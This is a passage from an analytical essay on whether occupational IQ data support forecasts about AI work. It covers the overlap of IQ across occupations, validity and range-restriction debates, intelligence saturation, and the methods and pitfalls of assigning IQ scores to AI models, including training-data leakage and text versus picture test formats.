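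Suppose nine glaziers have an average IQ of 112, while the experts' ratings predict 104. With an SD of 13, *ψ* is 169 ÷ 9, or 18.8. If *σ*² is 7, which roughly fits Wolfram's results, *γ* is 7 ÷ 25.8, or 0.27, and the estimate is 106. With 400 glaziers and the same average, *γ* would be 0.94 and the estimate would be between 111 and 112.

The method made the estimates for a typical occupation about 24% more precise, and the experts' ratings predicted the averages well. But with this method, the IQ for a rare job may come mostly from what American experts think the job demands, in which case it isn't independent evidence that demanding jobs attract people with high IQs.

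### How much occupations overlap

Wolfram's averages run from 114 for physical scientists to 87 for packers, bottlers, canners and fillers. How far the two groups overlap also depends on how much IQs vary within an occupation. He found that 24.1% of the variance in ability lies between occupations, so the other 75.9% lies between people who do the same job. With an overall SD of 15, the SD within an occupation is 15 × √0.759, or about 13 points.

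A score of 100 is 14 points, or 1.07 standard deviations, below the average for physical scientists. If scores follow a normal curve, about 14% of physical scientists score below 100. The same score is 13 points above the average for packers, and about 16% of packers score higher. A randomly chosen packer would outscore a randomly chosen physical scientist about one time in 14. If two jobs have averages only five points apart, a worker from the lower-scoring job would score higher 39% of the time.

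Some of this overlap comes from test error. The workers' scores have an SD of 14.3, but their reliability is 0.71, so true scores have an SD of only about 12. Three-quarters of the variance in true scores lies within occupations, which gives an SD of about 10.5 within each one. By this estimate, about 9% of physical scientists have true scores below 100, and 11% of packers have true scores above it. Both calculations assume that every occupation has the same spread, although Wolfram found slightly less variation in the higher-scoring ones.

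Older studies found larger differences between jobs. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who wrote extensively on *g*, analysed 39,600 American workers whom the Department of Labor had tested between the late 1940s and the late 1960s. Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware used test scores of people applying for jobs. This table compares the results that Wolfram collected with his own, and the last column applies the same calculation to each:

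| Study | People tested | Share of variance between occupations | SD within an occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart, 1947 | White enlisted men | 51% | 10.5 |
| Jensen, 1980 | US workers | 47% | 10.9 |
| Gottfredson, 1997 | US job applicants | 31% | 12.5 |
| Wolfram, 2023 | UK workers | 24% | 13.1 |
| Hauser, 2010 | Wisconsin graduates, first job | 22% | 13.2 |
| Hauser, 2010 | Wisconsin graduates, job in 1992–93 | 19% | 13.5 |

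Nobody knows why the shares differ so much. The early samples were less representative, and Hauser complained that the Department of Labor had collected its data haphazardly. The mix of jobs has also changed, and Britain may differ from the United States. The Wisconsin shares may be too low, because the study left out people who did not finish high school. Even with the highest share in the table, the SD within an occupation is 10.5 points, 70% of the SD in the whole population.

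The Army data show that scores in different occupations overlapped. The top tenth of lumberjacks scored above 116, while the bottom tenth of accountants scored below 114. A score of 100, slightly below that of the typical enlisted man, was within the middle 80% of scores in 154 of the 172 occupations for which Stewart had enough men to calculate that range.

Inferring a job from an IQ, as the forecast does, is even harder. Suppose one worker in 1,000 is a physical scientist. Half of physical scientists score above 114, but so do about 18% of all workers. Learning that a worker scored above 114 therefore raises the chance that the worker is a physical scientist from one in 1,000 to less than three in 1,000. Applying the table to an AI adds another problem, because everyone in the table is human.

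### Average, minimum and difficulty

People read the number beside an occupation in three ways:

- **Average:** the typical score of people who hold the job.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score at which someone could do the job.
- **Difficulty:** how much reasoning the tasks require.

Researchers have measured only the average IQ in each occupation. To find the minimum IQ a job requires, they would have to let people with low scores try it and record at which scores they begin to fail. To find how difficult the job is, they would have to study its tasks. The Army, Wisconsin and British researchers instead tested people and asked what work they did. Wolfram used difficulty ratings for rare jobs, but these are experts' opinions, and he used them only to predict average IQs.

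Two jobs with the same average IQ in a table can require very different minimum scores. Attendants at a museum that pays well and attracts many applicants with degrees might average 110, even though almost any adult could do the work. A team of actuaries might also average 110, but because people who scored below 100 kept failing the professional exams.

In the Army data, for example, plumbers from the northern states had a median of 105, and those from the southern states had a median of 87. Differences in the difficulty of the work probably don't explain a gap that large. Northern men had higher medians in almost all of the 33 occupations where Stewart could compare the regions, and the gap among labourers was 17 points. The regions may have differed in schooling and in the other jobs open to men who could have become plumbers. Only 52 of the plumbers were southern, so the exact gap is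 uncertain, but the gap among labourers is based on more than 7,000 men.

### Gottfredson's argument for minimum levels

Gottfredson gives the best-known defence of a link between IQ and what a job demands. In *g, Jobs, and Life*, she compares life to a set of mental tests in which the advantage of a higher *g* depends on the complexity of the task. A few extra points of IQ might make much more difference to someone who designs bridges than to someone who packs boxes. If so, people with low scores should find complex jobs much harder to enter and keep. Jensen went further and argued that most occupations have a threshold of intelligence that is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

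The spread of scores within occupations is what we would expect if jobs had a minimum IQ but no maximum. People with high scores turn up in every kind of job, but people with low scores are rare in the highest-scoring ones. Across the occupations in Stewart's study, the 10th percentile varied almost twice as much as the 90th. Occupations with higher medians also had less variation in scores, with a correlation of −0.80.

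Part of that pattern probably comes from the Army's scale. Among all white enlisted men, the 10th and 25th percentiles were 15 points apart, but the 75th and 90th were only 9 points apart. Any group of high scorers would therefore look more uniform than a group of low scorers, even if no job had a minimum score. Wolfram removed this distortion by converting ranks to a normal curve, and his correlation was only −0.28. Hauser found little or no such relationship in Wisconsin.

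There are also low scorers in demanding jobs. A tenth of Stewart's auditors scored below 88, even though the 10th percentile for accountants, who do similar work, was 114. But that is only about nine of 89 men, and a few coding errors could account for several of them. The British data are more persuasive, because even after the correction for test error, about one physical scientist in 20 would have a true score below 97. If physical science has a strict minimum, it must be at least 17 points below the occupation's average in the table.

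*Myths of the Meritocracy*, an American study of men's careers, rejects minimum IQs more directly, concluding that superior ability is not a prerequisite for desirable jobs. A 2021 study in the *British Medical Journal* went further and found virtually no difference in cognitive ability between neurosurgeons, aerospace engineers and the general public. That result deserves less weight because, as Wolfram points out, the study did not draw its participants at random and far too many of them had degrees, so its "general public" was probably well above average.

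Gottfredson is probably right that low scores are a bigger handicap in complex jobs. But the data fit a gradual decline in people's chances better than a fixed cut-off, and they don't establish a minimum IQ for any occupation. Her own figures for 72 occupations don't either, because they come from applicants, some of whom may have been unable to do the job.

### What else produces the averages

**Entry requirements.** Employers and professional bodies often require a degree, and people with higher IQs are more likely to get one. If universities chose students at random from people with IQs above 100, their graduates would have an average IQ of 112. Workers in any job open only to graduates would also average about 112, even if the daily work were easy.

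*Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course* (Hauser, 2010) found that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through education. Among people with the same amount of schooling, IQ had little influence on occupational standing or earnings. IQ still matters because it helps people get through school, but the finding suggests that much of the sorting takes place before anyone starts work. The average IQs in these tables therefore partly reflect what schools and universities select for.

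**Family background.** Parents can help with fees, contacts and advice, whatever their child's IQ. *Myths of the Meritocracy* finds that family background affects adult success mainly through factors other than ability. Wolfram's results suggest the opposite, because people in the same occupation were only slightly alike in their parents' education but much more alike in their test scores. But parents' education doesn't capture family wealth or connections.

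Family background may matter most among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the military service test. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but above €60,000 a year the average levelled off at about one SD above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers think extreme success owes more to family resources or luck than to ability. The study did not measure luck, so this is an interpretation of the plateau rather than a finding.

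People also choose jobs for reasons unrelated to IQ. In Wolfram's data, occupations differ more in their mix of men and women than in their workers' intelligence, and test scores don't explain why so few men become midwives. Some psychologists think that people gradually move towards jobs that match their abilities, which would widen the differences in ability between occupations as workers age. Wolfram found some support for this: occupation accounted for 30% of the variance in ability among the older half of his sample and 24% among the younger half. But he compared different generations at a single time. The Wisconsin study followed the same people for decades, and the share fell from 22% to 19%.

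**Personality and habits.** Wolfram also measured nine other traits, including openness to experience, willingness to take risks and the ability to delay gratification. Each varied less between occupations than intelligence did, with differences between occupations making up less than 10% of its variance. But the average ability to delay gratification in an occupation tracked its pay and status almost as closely as average intelligence did. When he combined intelligence with five personality traits, about half of the variation lay between occupations, roughly twice the share for intelligence alone. *Cognitive Ability, Wages, and Meritocracy*, an American study by Cawley, Conneely and colleagues, also concludes that *g* alone can't explain which occupations people enter.

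The job could also change the score, for instance if years of accounting made someone better at arithmetic tests. Wolfram recorded jobs and scores in the same period, so he can't rule this out, but he cites evidence that work has only a small effect on intelligence. The Wisconsin averages avoid this problem and still differ between occupations.

### Mistakes in popular tables

Labeling the averages "IQ required" is a serious mistake. Physical scientists average 114, so if that were a requirement, about half of them would be unqualified for the jobs they have. It also leads people to suppose that someone with an IQ of 105 can do every job listed below 105 and none listed above it.

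Other mistakes concern the numbers. Some are easy to catch by checking whether the table presents Army points as IQ points, whether the sample included women, and how many people represent each occupation. With 30 people and an SD of 13, the margin of error for an occupation's average is almost five points either way, so testing a different 30 people could move the job a long way up or down the ranking.

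Even a table with a source can mislead readers who don't know who was sampled. Neatorama's *IQ Distribution of Various Jobs* (2007) reposted a chart from Hauser's paper on Wisconsin high school graduates, many of whom had never been to university. A commenter sensibly questioned the minimum of 30 cases per occupation, but mistook the sample for University of Wisconsin graduates.

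## How to judge whether more IQ means better work

An occupation's average IQ doesn't show whether its higher-scoring members do the job better. Anyone who expects an AI with a very high IQ to outperform human workers is assuming that higher scorers do better work, and that this pattern continues above the range of human scores. To measure the link in people, psychologists give a mental test to workers in the same job and compare their scores with how well they do it.

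### The validity coefficient

A validity coefficient is the correlation between a test score and a later outcome, such as job performance. With a coefficient of 0.30, workers who score one SD above average on the test perform 0.30 SDs above average at work. Differences in test scores account for 9% (0.30²) of the variation in performance.

Performance usually means a supervisor's rating, which is a rough measure. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. This disagreement lowers the observed correlation between ability and performance. To correct for it, researchers divide that correlation by the square root of the correlation between ratings. An observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.28 ÷ √0.60, or 0.36.

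### Range restriction

Researchers can compare job performance only among people who were hired, and those people often have a narrower range of IQ scores than everyone who applied. This narrowing, called range restriction, weakens the correlation between IQ and performance.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm. Their IQs average 100 with an SD of 15, and IQ correlates at 0.50 with how well they would do the job. The firm hires the 500 who score above 100. These recruits have an average IQ of 112 and an SD of about 9, which is 0.60 of the applicants' SD. Effort, experience and luck vary as much as before, so IQ accounts for a smaller share of the differences in performance. If *R* is the correlation among applicants and *u* is the ratio of the two SDs, the correlation among recruits is

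*r* = *uR* ÷ √(1 − *R*²(1 − *u*²)).

Here that is 0.30 ÷ √0.84, or 0.33. A researcher who studied only the recruits would find this correlation and could reverse the formula to recover the 0.50.

The correction works only if the researcher knows *u*, and most studies have no data on the applicants. The right correction also depends on how the firm hired. If it had hired the half of applicants who did best in an interview that correlates at 0.50 with IQ, the SD of the recruits' IQs would have fallen only from 15 to 13.8. A researcher who assumed that the firm had hired on IQ would then correct far too much.

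### The dispute over the size of the correlation

For years, the standard figure for how well mental tests predict job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They took it from Hunter's earlier analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had tested in hundreds of studies. In jobs of medium complexity, the average observed correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Correcting for disagreement between supervisors raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

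Sackett and colleagues reject Hunter's correction for range restriction. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from all the jobs and used the spread of their test scores in place of the applicants'. He estimated that the standard deviation within each job was 0.67 of the standard deviation among applicants. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores, so the firms must have hired by other methods. To narrow the range as much as Hunter assumed, those methods would have had to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find for any common method was about 0.50. In 264 later studies of the same test battery, the ratio of the two standard deviations was 0.94.

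College admissions show that range restriction is easy to overestimate. Sackett and two colleagues studied 174 American colleges, which admitted 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen only by scores on the SAT entrance test, the SD of those scores among their students would have been about 65% of the SD among applicants. It was about 83%, because colleges also consider other things and some applicants go elsewhere.

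Without the correction for range restriction, several large collections of studies give an average validity of 0.31. More recent studies give lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) found that researchers had corrected too much because they compared workers with the whole nation instead of with local applicants. Progress Focused's *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024) reports that Steel and Fariborzi's estimate goes as low as 0.16.

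#### The case for larger corrections

Other researchers think the older corrections were justified or even too small. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le estimated that earlier work had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%, which would put the correlation at around 0.65.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies directly to Sackett. The three researchers point out that missing applicant data doesn't mean no restriction occurred. They cite evidence that the SD of ability scores among workers is typically about 0.70 of that among applicants. They note that studies of current workers and studies that follow applicants find similar correlations, which suggests that range restriction affects both about equally. They would use national figures for applicants, reduced by about 10% because the people who apply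 for any one job are more alike than applicants in general.

*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* objects to supervisors' ratings instead. In Project A, a large US Army study, general mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on supervisors' and colleagues' ratings, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. Ratings could understate what ability contributes, because a supervisor may reward a pleasant manner or fail to notice good work. But a proficiency test may have more in common with an IQ test than ordinary work does.

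For supervisors' ratings, the evidence favours a figure closer to 0.31 than to 0.51. The later studies of Hunter's own test battery found little restriction, and correcting by as much as 10% would raise 0.31 only to about 0.34. But Oh and colleagues are right that we can't assume restriction is this small in every firm. The Army results also suggest that ability matters more for what workers can do than for how supervisors rate them.

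Even if general ability is useful, it isn't clearly the best predictor of job performance. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* lists Sackett's revised figures for other methods, including 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for samples of the work itself.

### What 15 more IQ points are worth

Fifteen IQ points equal one SD, so a validity coefficient translates directly into an expected gain. This table compares workers with IQs of 115 and 100 in the same job.

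| Validity coefficient | Expected gain in performance | Percentile of expected performance | Chance that the worker with 115 does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.22 SD | 59th | 56% |
| 0.31 | 0.31 SD | 62nd | 59% |
| 0.51 | 0.51 SD | 69th | 66% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 SD | 74th | 73% |

Suppose salespeople at a firm sell 100 machines a year on average, with an SD of 20. Salespeople with IQs 15 points higher would sell, on average, about four more machines a year if the validity is 0.22, six more if it is 0.31 and ten more if it is 0.51. A manager would be glad of any of these gains across a large staff, but she couldn't use them to predict one salesperson's sales with much accuracy.

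The table assumes that IQs in the group have an SD of 15, but IQs tend to vary less among people in the same job. If their SD is 13, as in Wolfram's British data, 15 points is 1.15 SDs, and a coefficient of 0.31 measured among them implies a gain of 0.36 SDs. The table also compares different people, so some of the gain may come from schooling or other advantages that go with a high IQ. Raising one worker's IQ by 15 points might therefore improve their work less.

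### Does the benefit stop at the top?

A single coefficient describes a straight line, where each extra point of IQ adds the same amount, but the real relation could level off. The best-known evidence that it does is the Swedish study by Keuschnigg and colleagues, in which average test scores stopped rising with pay among high earners.

The study included the 59,387 Swedish-born men who entered the labour force between 1991 and 2003, had taken the military's compulsory test at 18 or 19, and had careers that could be followed for 11 years around the age of 40. Test scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.45 and an SD of 1.98, according to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that quotes the paper. The plateau covered roughly the best-paid tenth of the men. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive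 ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

One objection is that the test has too few levels at the top. A nine-point scale of this type normally puts everyone more than 1.75 SDs above average in the highest group, which starts at an IQ of about 126. A man with an IQ of 127 and a man with an IQ of 160 would both score 9, so the study can't show whether the second man would earn more.

But this can't explain the plateau. Top earners averaged the equivalent of an IQ of about 115, so most of them were well below the highest group and had room to score higher. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) compared a similar nine-point scale with a much finer score for the same Finnish men, and both gave almost the same curve.

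Terviö found no plateau in Finland. His main sample included 336,000 Finnish men with test scores and 11 years of earnings, from age 35 to 45. Up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, his results closely resemble the Swedish ones. Above that, average ability in Finland starts to rise faster. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged about the 68th percentile on the test, and men in the top 1% of earnings averaged the 80th. His wage data replaced the very highest wages with a lower figure, but that should have flattened the curve, so it doesn't explain the steeper rise.

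Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. High earners may report their income differently in each country, or future high earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. His paper is a first draft that he describes as very preliminary, so it doesn't refute the Swedish finding. But a plateau that doesn't appear in a neighbouring country is weak evidence of a general limit.

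#### The ability of high earners and the earnings of able people

Both studies also report the average ability of people at each level of pay, but the forecast depends on how well people do at each level of ability. The two can differ widely. Suppose 100 people have an IQ of 145 and 900 have an IQ of 115, and one in ten of the first group gets a top job, compared with one in twenty of the second. The top jobs then go to 10 people with an IQ of 145 and 45 with an IQ of 115. Their average IQ is only about 120, even though people with an IQ of 145 were twice as likely to get one of these jobs.

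Terviö also found that average earnings rose with ability all the way up the scale, slightly faster near the top. He cites another Finnish study, of patents, in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

The same distinction applies to Terman's study of high-scoring children, which tested two future Nobel prizewinners and rejected them because their scores were too low. For every child who scores above 140, there are about 260 who don't, so many prizewinners could come from the larger group even if a higher IQ always improved a person's chances.

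#### Comparisons at the top of the scale

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the idea that extra ability stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four long-term studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher ability in youth tended to have better results later in life on most of the educational, occupational, health and social outcomes studied. The relation was usually either close to a straight line or too weak to matter, and allowing for a curve rarely made a practical difference.

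This is good evidence against a threshold at 120, but much weaker evidence about very high scores, because ordinary samples contain so few of them. Among 48,558 typical people, we would expect about 66 to have an IQ above 145 and one or two above 160.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, focused on this end of the scale. The researchers gave the SAT to children of about 12 or 13. The test is meant for students several years older, so it could separate children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age. The researchers then followed the children for decades. Among those in the top 1% for their age, the highest-scoring quarter in mathematics later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific papers, than the lowest quarter.

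These results don't require an unusually strong link between IQ and achievement. Suppose the two correlate at 0.31 and both follow a normal curve. The chance of being among the top 0.1% of achievers would be 0.06% for someone with an IQ of 100, 0.6% for someone with 135, where the top 1% begins, and 2.6% for someone with 160. The person with 160 is four times as likely to reach that group as the person with 135, although neither probably will.

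The children in the study came from talent searches instead of a random sample, and their scores are for mathematics, not general IQ. High scorers may also have received more encouragement and better teaching. But the study makes a general plateau at the 99th percentile unlikely, at least for scientific and technical work.

### Intelligence saturation

Even if more intelligent workers always do better, a whole economy might gain less and less from added intelligence. The neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu argue in a 2025 Brookings working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, that thinking is useful only in combination with physical things. A better recipe still needs a cook, and better teaching materials still need a teacher and a classroom.

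They divide work into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers tasks that people can do remotely, such as writing and programming. The physical sector covers everything that someone must do in person, including surgery and arguing a case in court. Total output is

*Y* = [*τP*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *τ*)*I*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>,

where *P* is what the physical sector produces, *I* is what the intelligence sector produces, and *τ* is the weight on the physical sector. The value of *ρ* determines how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, they are complements, like cars and drivers, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If *ρ* is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, like trains and planes.

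Suppose physical output stays at 1 and both sectors have equal weight. With *ρ* = −1, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/*I*), so *Y* stays below 2 however large *I* gets. With *ρ* = 0.5, *Y* has no upper limit as *I* grows.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output if complements (*ρ* = −1) | Output if substitutes (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
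| 100 | 1.98 | 30.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 250,500 |

In the complements column, doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 raises output by a third, but raising it from 100 to a million adds only about 1%, because at 100 almost all the delay and waste already comes from the physical side.

Kording and Marinescu treat the sectors as complements, using a figure borrowed from estimates of how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines. They also point out that physical capacity grows slowly. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. They say the price of AI halves every six months, and at that rate the same fivefold fall would take 14 months.

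Their evidence for saturation is suggestive but not strong. Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10% a year, but this may be because the easier discoveries came first. They cite the Swedish plateau, which the Finnish data do not support. They also cite studies in which chatbots saved workers only a few per cent of their time, but those studies tested weaker systems than today's. None of this measures *ρ* directly for intelligence and physical work.

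People who expect explosive growth can accept the formula but reject the numbers. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that unlimited growth is possible if the sectors are substitutes, or if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones, as when video calls replaced some business trips. People who expect explosive growth can also reply that physical output need not stay fixed. If AI systems design better robots, and those robots build factories and more robots, *P* rises too. When both sectors grow tenfold, total output grows tenfold, whatever the value of *ρ*.

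The limit could also be far off. With *ρ* = −1 and a weight of only 0.1 on the physical sector, output could rise tenfold before levelling off. More intelligence alone would eventually stop increasing output, but the argument doesn't show that the economy is near that point.

### Beyond the human range

No human data can show how well someone with an IQ of 300 would work. Even if such a score has a clear meaning, which is doubtful, forecasters have to extend a line from people who mostly score between 70 and 130, and small differences in the line's slope lead to very large differences in the forecast. At a validity of 0.31, a salesperson with an IQ of 300 would be 4.1 SDs above average and sell about 183 machines a year instead of 100. At a validity of 0.51, they would sell 236. If the benefit stopped at an IQ of 145, they would sell 119 at the lower validity. We can't tell from ordinary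 workers whether the benefit stops there, because so few of them score that high.

Extending the line to an AI also assumes that the AI has the other abilities that people in these studies share. A salesperson with a high IQ can also drive to a customer, remember last month's conversation and notice that someone is losing patience. An AI with the same score may be unable to do some of these things, and the coefficient doesn't measure how much they matter because nearly everyone in the studies could do them.

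## How AI systems are given IQ scores

Premise 4 of the forecast is that an AI system can be placed on the IQ scale. People have assigned IQs to AI systems by giving them tests written for humans, by converting their results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems), by counting how few humans could match a result, and by relying on their own impressions.

The score depends heavily on the method, so a forecaster could choose from very different IQs for the same model. VentureBeat reports that the website AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, at about 75, which is lower than the scores of 95% of people. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning on parts of a Wechsler test.

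### Wechsler tests

In 2023, Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, tested ChatGPT with the third edition of the Wechsler adult scale. As he explains in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, he copied questions from five of the eleven subtests into the chat window. All five were verbal subtests, with tasks such as defining words and solving arithmetic problems. ChatGPT's estimated verbal IQ was 155. On the normal curve, about one person in 8,000 scores that high, so the norm sample of 2,450 people probably included nobody at that level.

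Roivainen left out the five nonverbal subtests because ChatGPT had no eyes or hands. This would matter less with a human examinee, since people with high verbal IQs usually do well on the other subtests too. But ChatGPT failed a question that few adults with a verbal IQ of 155 would miss. When Roivainen asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it couldn't tell which Sebastian he meant, although the question contains the answer.

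Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested ten models on the fourth edition of the same scale. They turned the instructions in the test manual into prompts, and gave the picture tasks to the six models that could process images. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers, and the team converted the totals using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They left out Block Design, which requires moving real cubes, and all the tests of processing speed, so they couldn't calculate a full-scale IQ for any model. These are four of the results:

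| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three scores average 124, but 124 is not a good estimate of any of them. At most about one person in 500 in the human norm sample had a verbal score as far above their perceptual score as Claude's was. The models had high verbal and memory scores without the higher perceptual scores that usually accompany them in people.

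#### Digit span

Working memory tests can also give language models an advantage over people. In Digit Span, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the examinee repeats it. People find this hard because they hear the digits once and have to remember them. A language model has the digits in its prompt the whole time, so the task is more like copying from a page. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions gave the models this kind of advantage.

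The longest string in the test has nine digits. All ten models repeated it, as do 17.5% of people in their late twenties. Even Gemini Nano, a small model that Google built to run on devices, repeated all nine digits, although it could reverse no more than three. The test stops at nine because few people need a longer string, so it can't show how many more digits the models could repeat.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder tests, with strings of up to 1,600 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two later Gemini models in the study picked the correct copy from four options every time. Under the assumptions that made 27 digits worth an IQ of 300, repeating 1,600 digits would be worth about 16,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the result doesn't measure intelligence, because the task doesn't test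 the same thing in AI models as it does in people.

#### The same problem in words and pictures

The 2026 study also tested the models on 39 algebra problems, each given once in words and once in pictures. In each problem, coloured shapes sat on balanced scales, and the model had to work out which shapes would balance one more scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems in words and 28% in pictures. A person who understood the algebra would presumably do about equally well on both.

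Galatzer-Levy and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that the models' architecture favours language. Their later results weaken that explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% in both forms. It still had some trouble finding the missing part of a picture, succeeding 80% of the time, up from 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The perceptual scores from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models.

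The newer tests score AI models relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a high score means that a model does better than that older model. It isn't an IQ in the human sense. This scale avoids the ceiling of the human tests, but it can't be used to compare models with people, and the forecast depends on that comparison.

### TrackingAI's Mensa scores

Most of the AI IQs in news reports come from TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott tests AI models. It uses a public test of 35 picture puzzles from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), models that can process images receive the original pictures, and the rest receive descriptions in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask the question up to ten times and counts the latest answer. The published scores are averages of recent runs, such as the seven-run average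 reported in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* reports a later score of 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro in early April 2026. A ranking that also uses April 2026 data puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 145, level with xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode.

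The fall from 150 to 145 could reflect a difference of only one or two questions. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, which The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* equates with beating nine people in ten, or an IQ of about 119. If a perfect score corresponds to an IQ of about 150, the remaining ten questions add roughly three points each.

#### Leaked questions

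Because the Mensa test is public, its questions and answers may be in AI models' training data. Lott therefore wrote a second test and kept it off the internet. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. One person in 122 would score 136 or higher, while one in seven would score 116 or higher.

Leaked answers may explain much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it, since CryptoSlate describes the offline test as harder. Using an unpublished test doesn't remove the benefit of practice either. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, points out in TechCrunch's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* that IQ tests reuse similar patterns, and a model has in effect practised on the many examples online. A person who had seen thousands of such puzzles would also do better than the norm sample, without being better at other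 kinds of reasoning.

Offline scores have risen too. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports 130 for GPT-5.5 Pro. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 136 in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 followed with 130. Fifteen months after o3, the best model matched o3's public score on questions it had probably never seen. Memorised answers can't explain that improvement, but more practice on similar puzzles might explain some of it.

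#### Puzzles put into words

Some models get very different scores depending on whether they see the puzzles or read descriptions of them. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists these results from April 2026:

| Model | Puzzles as pictures | Puzzles in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 139 | 133 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 133 | 145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 132 | 141 |
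| GPT-5.3 | 109 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 130 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than 98% of people when it was given written descriptions of the puzzles, but lower than 88% of them when it was given the pictures. Part of the reason may be that a description identifies details that the test-taker would otherwise have to find. Suppose a puzzle shows a grid of shapes in which a small dot moves one corner clockwise each time. Someone looking at the picture must first notice the dot among the other details. If a description says where the dot is in each square, the model doesn't have to find it. The people in the norm sample saw pictures, so only the model's picture scores can be fairly compared with theirs.

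GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 on the questions described in words is harder to believe. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a closely related model, scored 133 on the same descriptions, so a testing fault seems more likely than a real weakness. Still, a reader who saw only one row of a ranking could conclude that GPT-5.4 Pro was exceptionally gifted or seriously impaired, depending on the row.

The disadvantage models have when questions are given as pictures seems to be disappearing, as it did with the algebra problems. In June 2025, the ten highest-scoring models in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) were all given the questions as text, and GPT-4o scored 63 when given the pictures. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test with either text or pictures.

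### Converting benchmark results: AI IQ

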